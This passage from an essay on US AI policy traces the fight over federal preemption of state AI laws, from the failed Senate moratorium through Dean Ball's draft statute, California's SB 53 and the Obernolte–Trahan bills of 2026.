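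Adler counted duties on developers, so his figure leaves out most laws on people who use AI. If a fifth of the 600 bills that were really about AI became law, there would be 120 new laws a year, close to the 107 that New York University counted for 2024. Many of those are narrow, but a company that sells an AI hiring tool or a chatbot may have to obey several. Mowshowitz himself gave an example of a law he thought foolish. Illinois had just banned therapy chatbots, and a congressman from the state wanted the whole country to follow. The moratorium would probably have blocked the Illinois ban.

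The count also gives every law equal weight, although one strict law in California can affect products sold everywhere. Laws accumulate, too, so at eight a year a frontier developer would face 80 after a decade if no state repealed any. Adler's figures are therefore a good answer to the claim that the 1,000 bills show states are stifling frontier AI, but a weaker one to Thierer, who was mostly worried about small firms building applications.

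### Why the moratorium lost

Mowshowitz was pleased with the result but thought the debate had been terrible. By his account, the important opposition came from Republicans, including some of Trump's most committed supporters. They distrusted large technology companies and worried about children, privacy, copyright and bias against conservatives. Democrats had opposed the moratorium from the start but were in the minority, so only Republicans could change the outcome.

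Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone on the winning side except Rogan had mentioned catastrophic risk, though he presumed that it had influenced some people who did not say so. His own posts contain a few more exceptions. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and Steve Bannon talked about the singularity, the point at which AI outruns human control. But Greene spent most of her statement on states' rights, property and jobs in her district. Transformer likewise judged that the vote was a smaller victory for the AI safety movement than it first appeared.

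Mowshowitz argued that a coalition against a bad bill can use every objection to it, including ones that matter little to some of its members. He did not conclude that safety advocates should hide their reasons, because to pass a good bill, people have to explain what it is really for. He also complained that nobody on either side of the fight had offered a long-term plan for governing AI.

### The 99–1 tally

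Mowshowitz first explained the lopsided vote by saying that no senator wanted to be on record supporting the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail. Chilson said that it had not been a real vote, and that senators had arranged the near-unanimous result to save face. Mowshowitz saw Chilson's account only after publishing his post. He wrote that he disagreed with Chilson about many things but had no reason to disbelieve him here, and he rewrote the post's ending.

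He still thought that support had collapsed first. In *AI #123* he agreed with the AI commentator Daniel Eth that a preference cascade had occurred, in which people who have kept their doubts to themselves speak up once enough others have. On this account, senators began to abandon the moratorium as soon as a majority against it looked likely. Republican leaders then decided that everyone should vote the same way, which hid the party's divisions.

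The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also warned against taking the tally at face value. It argued that the provision failed because of how its drafters had shaped it to fit the reconciliation rules, and that many senators might still support a ban on state AI laws. Blackburn certainly objected to the drafting, but the Republican governors objected to the idea itself.

Judging by public statements, roughly 52 senators actually opposed the moratorium: the 47 Democrats and independents, and five Republicans. Ron Johnson, Rick Scott, Hawley and Blackburn had come out against it by mid-June, and Susan Collins later co-sponsored the amendment to remove it. Because the leadership chose a show of unity, nobody knows how many of the other 48 senators would have voted to keep it.

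## Dean Ball and preemption in exchange for federal rules

Dean Ball shared Thierer's worry about state AI laws, but he was willing to accept new federal duties for the largest AI companies in order to limit those laws. In June 2024 he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that regulation of AI models themselves should be federal. He also helped write a bill against state laws like SB 1047. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* described such laws as de facto bans on open research. Ball's newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, has covered state overregulation almost from the start.

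Ball separates building a model from using one. He thinks a state may decide how its schools and therapists use AI and which systems its agencies buy, but should not make a developer change a product just to serve customers in that state. This distinction is easier to apply than Chilson's test of whether a law's effects cross the state's border, because a court mainly has to ask whom the law regulates. Some cases are still hard, such as when a company both trains a chatbot and sells it.

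Ball worked in the White House while Congress argued over the moratorium. 80,000 Hours, which later interviewed him, describes him as the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. He had left after five months by 14 August 2025, when the podcast *Scaling Laws* introduced him as a former senior policy adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Michael Kratsios, the head of that office, backed the moratorium. Ball does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium, and the essay he wrote about preemption that autumn does not mention it.

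### Ball's draft statute

That essay, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, introduced a federal statute Ball had drafted, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It used Thierer's term "learning period" but set the period at three years.

During those years no state could adopt or enforce a law that put "new substantive obligations on AI developers" in any of four areas: the use of AI to set prices, discrimination by AI systems, disclosure requirements, and mental health. In those areas, the override applied only to duties about how developers build, train, evaluate or release their models. A state could still forbid therapists from using a chatbot with patients, but it could not order the developer to retrain the chatbot to protect users' mental health. Generally applicable laws would still apply to AI.

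The word "new" makes the scope uncertain. If it means duties created after the federal law takes effect, California could have kept enforcing its existing AI laws. But the draft also bars states from enforcing such laws, and that ban would add little if it covered only laws they could no longer adopt. The four areas also leave a gap. Ball mentions bioweapons as one subject state legislators might take up, but a law requiring safeguards against bioweapons would fall in none of the four areas unless it also required disclosure.

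In return, any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past three years would have to publish a safety and security framework. The framework would have to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks and which results would make it stop training or withhold a model. It would also have to cover the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and risks from models the company uses only internally. Ball defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, by means such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

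Developers of language models for children would also have to publish a model specification, which describes how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. So would developers with at least 25 million monthly American users if minors might foreseeably use their products. Both groups would also have to describe their protections for minors. Ball set separate thresholds for the specification and the safety framework because a company may need one but not the other. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has many users but probably spends too little on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily but has no public product whose behaviour it could specify.

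The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties. They would be permanent, while the override of state law would expire after three years. But the duties would only require disclosure, so a developer could offer children no special protection as long as it said so.

Ball relied on the common law to compensate people for actual harm. He pointed out that AI companies lack the broad protection from lawsuits that Section 230, a 1996 federal law, gives internet services. Under his draft, courts would have to consider who controlled the system in each case and whether the developer ran it or released it for others to download, but the draft does not settle who is liable.

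The exchange is uneven. Federal safety disclosures would replace state ones, but no federal AI rule would replace the state laws on pricing or discrimination. Ball knew this was awkward. He cited Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had argued that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules. Ball accepted that people do not agree on the right rules for AI. He wanted Congress to give them a few years in which they might.

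### California's SB 53

Ball modelled his safety framework on SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in late September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the law filled a void left by Congress. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators softened the bill by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, exempting false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and giving developers earning less than $500 million a lighter reporting duty.

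The legislators also barred California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. This replaced local rules with a single state standard, much as Ball wanted Congress to replace state rules with a federal one.

### What Mowshowitz wanted in return

When Amodei proposed a federal transparency rule in June 2025, Mowshowitz called it "the least you can do", and Ball's draft would require only a little more. But Mowshowitz does not object to every exchange of preemption for federal rules. In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework under which Congress could override state laws only if it enacted at least the duties Anthropic listed, and only in the areas those duties covered. Mowshowitz agreed in *AI #173* that Congress should preempt only what it deliberately chooses to preempt. He added that Congress could choose to rule out particular types of regulation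 entirely, which could include something like Ball's bar on state pricing laws.

Ball and Mowshowitz differ over how much companies should give up. Ball thinks detailed government rules on reducing frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solve, so he would let companies choose and publish their own methods. Mowshowitz wrote that rules are pointless without enforcement, and that a law relying only on fines needs large ones. He also criticised Anthropic's framework for ignoring models that companies develop and use internally, an issue on which Ball's draft is stronger.

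Ball and Mowshowitz also disagree about slowing AI down. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that AI developers should have a way to pause together and verify that the others had stopped. Ball asked what conditions would trigger such a pause, and warned that once the option existed, people would be tempted to use it and might have no way to resume. Mowshowitz granted that nobody had specified the conditions, but thought this was a reason to start work on them. Ball worries more about controls that outlast their purpose, so he sees little harm in a short bar on state laws. Mowshowitz thinks three years is a long time to leave the states unable to act.

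### The defence bill and the executive order

While Ball was proposing an exchange, Republicans in Congress tried again without publicly offering one. On 20 November 2025 they began trying to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Bullock noted in *AI Federalism* that nobody had published the text four days later. According to the Center for American Progress, the argument for the new push was that the American economy was the "hottest" in the world and that state overregulation threatened its growth. The defence bill passed without the provision.

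President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered inconsistent with federal policy. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of their remaining BEAD money, a threat much like the one in the Senate's version of the moratorium. But an executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the Justice Department still has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute does.

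The White House therefore still needed Congress, and in 2026 it put forward a preemption proposal. Just Security objected that the proposal borrowed terms from other areas of law, such as "undue burden", that have no established meaning in preemption cases. Almost the same words had caused problems for the Blackburn–Cruz compromise.

Blackburn, whose withdrawal ended that compromise, introduced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, short for *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*. Its stated aims include protecting children and creators, two of the groups she had said the moratorium would expose. She was evidently willing to consider a national rule if it did so.

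### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the announcement helped persuade Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to support a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. On 4 June he and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a 269-page discussion draft, which legislators use to collect objections before they introduce a bill.

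For three years, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate the use of AI and enforce generally applicable laws.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that would receive $100 million a year through 2029. CAISI would also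 license private auditors to check each large developer's plan and whether the company followed it.

Bullock found that the sponsors had copied some of the transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. However, the draft's fines could be much larger, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

Mowshowitz discussed the draft in *AI #172*. He had not read it in full and relied partly on Anthropic's model Fable to explain it. He called the draft a serious offer and gave it credit for the outside audits, which he described as semi-annual. But he was inclined to judge the section on frontier risks "net negative as drafted", though he expected the rest of the bill to do modest good.

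He thought companies would give up too little. CAISI itself would not have to audit anyone, and the ban on false statements covered only those a company made knowingly, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could also refuse to publish anything and pay $365 million a year, which the richest developers could afford. He also objected that the draft would block state restrictions he considers useful, those on developing dangerous models, while leaving alone the state rules that slow down the everyday use of AI.

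Some of his criticisms do not match the sponsors' summary. He saw no means of enforcement beyond the fines, but according to the summary, federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions, so a court could order a company to publish its plan. He also wrote that the federal duties would expire along with the preemption, but the three-year limit in the summary applies only to the preemption, so the duties would continue after the states regained their powers. The summary gives no interval for the audits. These corrections make the federal rules stronger than he supposed, but do not address his objection to which state laws the draft would block.

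Bullock also called the draft net negative, mainly because the preemption was too broad. Some commentators thought it would override only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and he would have accepted that exchange. But he expected courts to interpret "specifically regulating" more broadly, and no existing preemption law uses the phrase. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could override several state laws on developers, including those three. It is unclear whether the draft would override California's AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries, because a court would have to decide whether that law regulates training or only what a company says about it.

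Bullock also made the best argument for the federal half of the draft. SB 53 lets a company comply by publishing a vague safety framework, and he cited xAI's, which describes the company's practices only in cursory terms. The Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks. Illinois requires outside audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. These advantages depend on officials using the powers well, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

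The sponsors mostly defended the draft as a basis for negotiation. In the statement *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the draft set one national standard for developing models while letting states protect children. But Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for the three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

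### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, credited outside experts and civil society groups with improving it (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The new preemption clause covers three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Its wording closely follows Ball's, including the bar on "new substantive obligations". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently do not think the word "new" protects laws already in force. States could still protect minors and decide how their own agencies use AI.

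This is close to the like-for-like exchange Bullock wanted, because the bill imposes federal duties on each of the three subjects. The bill also appears to leave states free to require particular safeguards in frontier models, though companies could argue in court that such a rule conflicts with the federal scheme. But the preemption has no expiry date, so if federal audits proved weak, states could not bring back their own after three years.

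The duties depend on a company's size. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need an independent audit every year. Those that spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed assessor to judge continually whether their safeguards were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

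The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The official summary of the June draft did not include such a power. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

On 12 June the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and Bullock criticised the administration for improvising with powers that Congress had not designed for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, which the affected company could challenge in court.

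### Preemption in late 2026

In September 2026, LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as being before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a more demanding plan for federal law, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under the principle in Anthropic's June framework, a federal law that covered more subjects could override more state laws.

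According to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to their own advantage. The charge has some merit. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare Thierer's dorm-room founder from its audits, but a laboratory that spends $1 billion to catch up with Anthropic would still have to pay for them.

Sacks's reply also shows why an agreement is difficult. He backed the moratorium, and in June Mowshowitz reported that blocking state AI laws was still the White House's main demand in negotiations over technology policy. An ordinary preemption bill would need some Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trahan accepted preemption only in return for federal duties. If the White House rejects such duties because it thinks they favor the leading companies, it has little else to offer Democrats.
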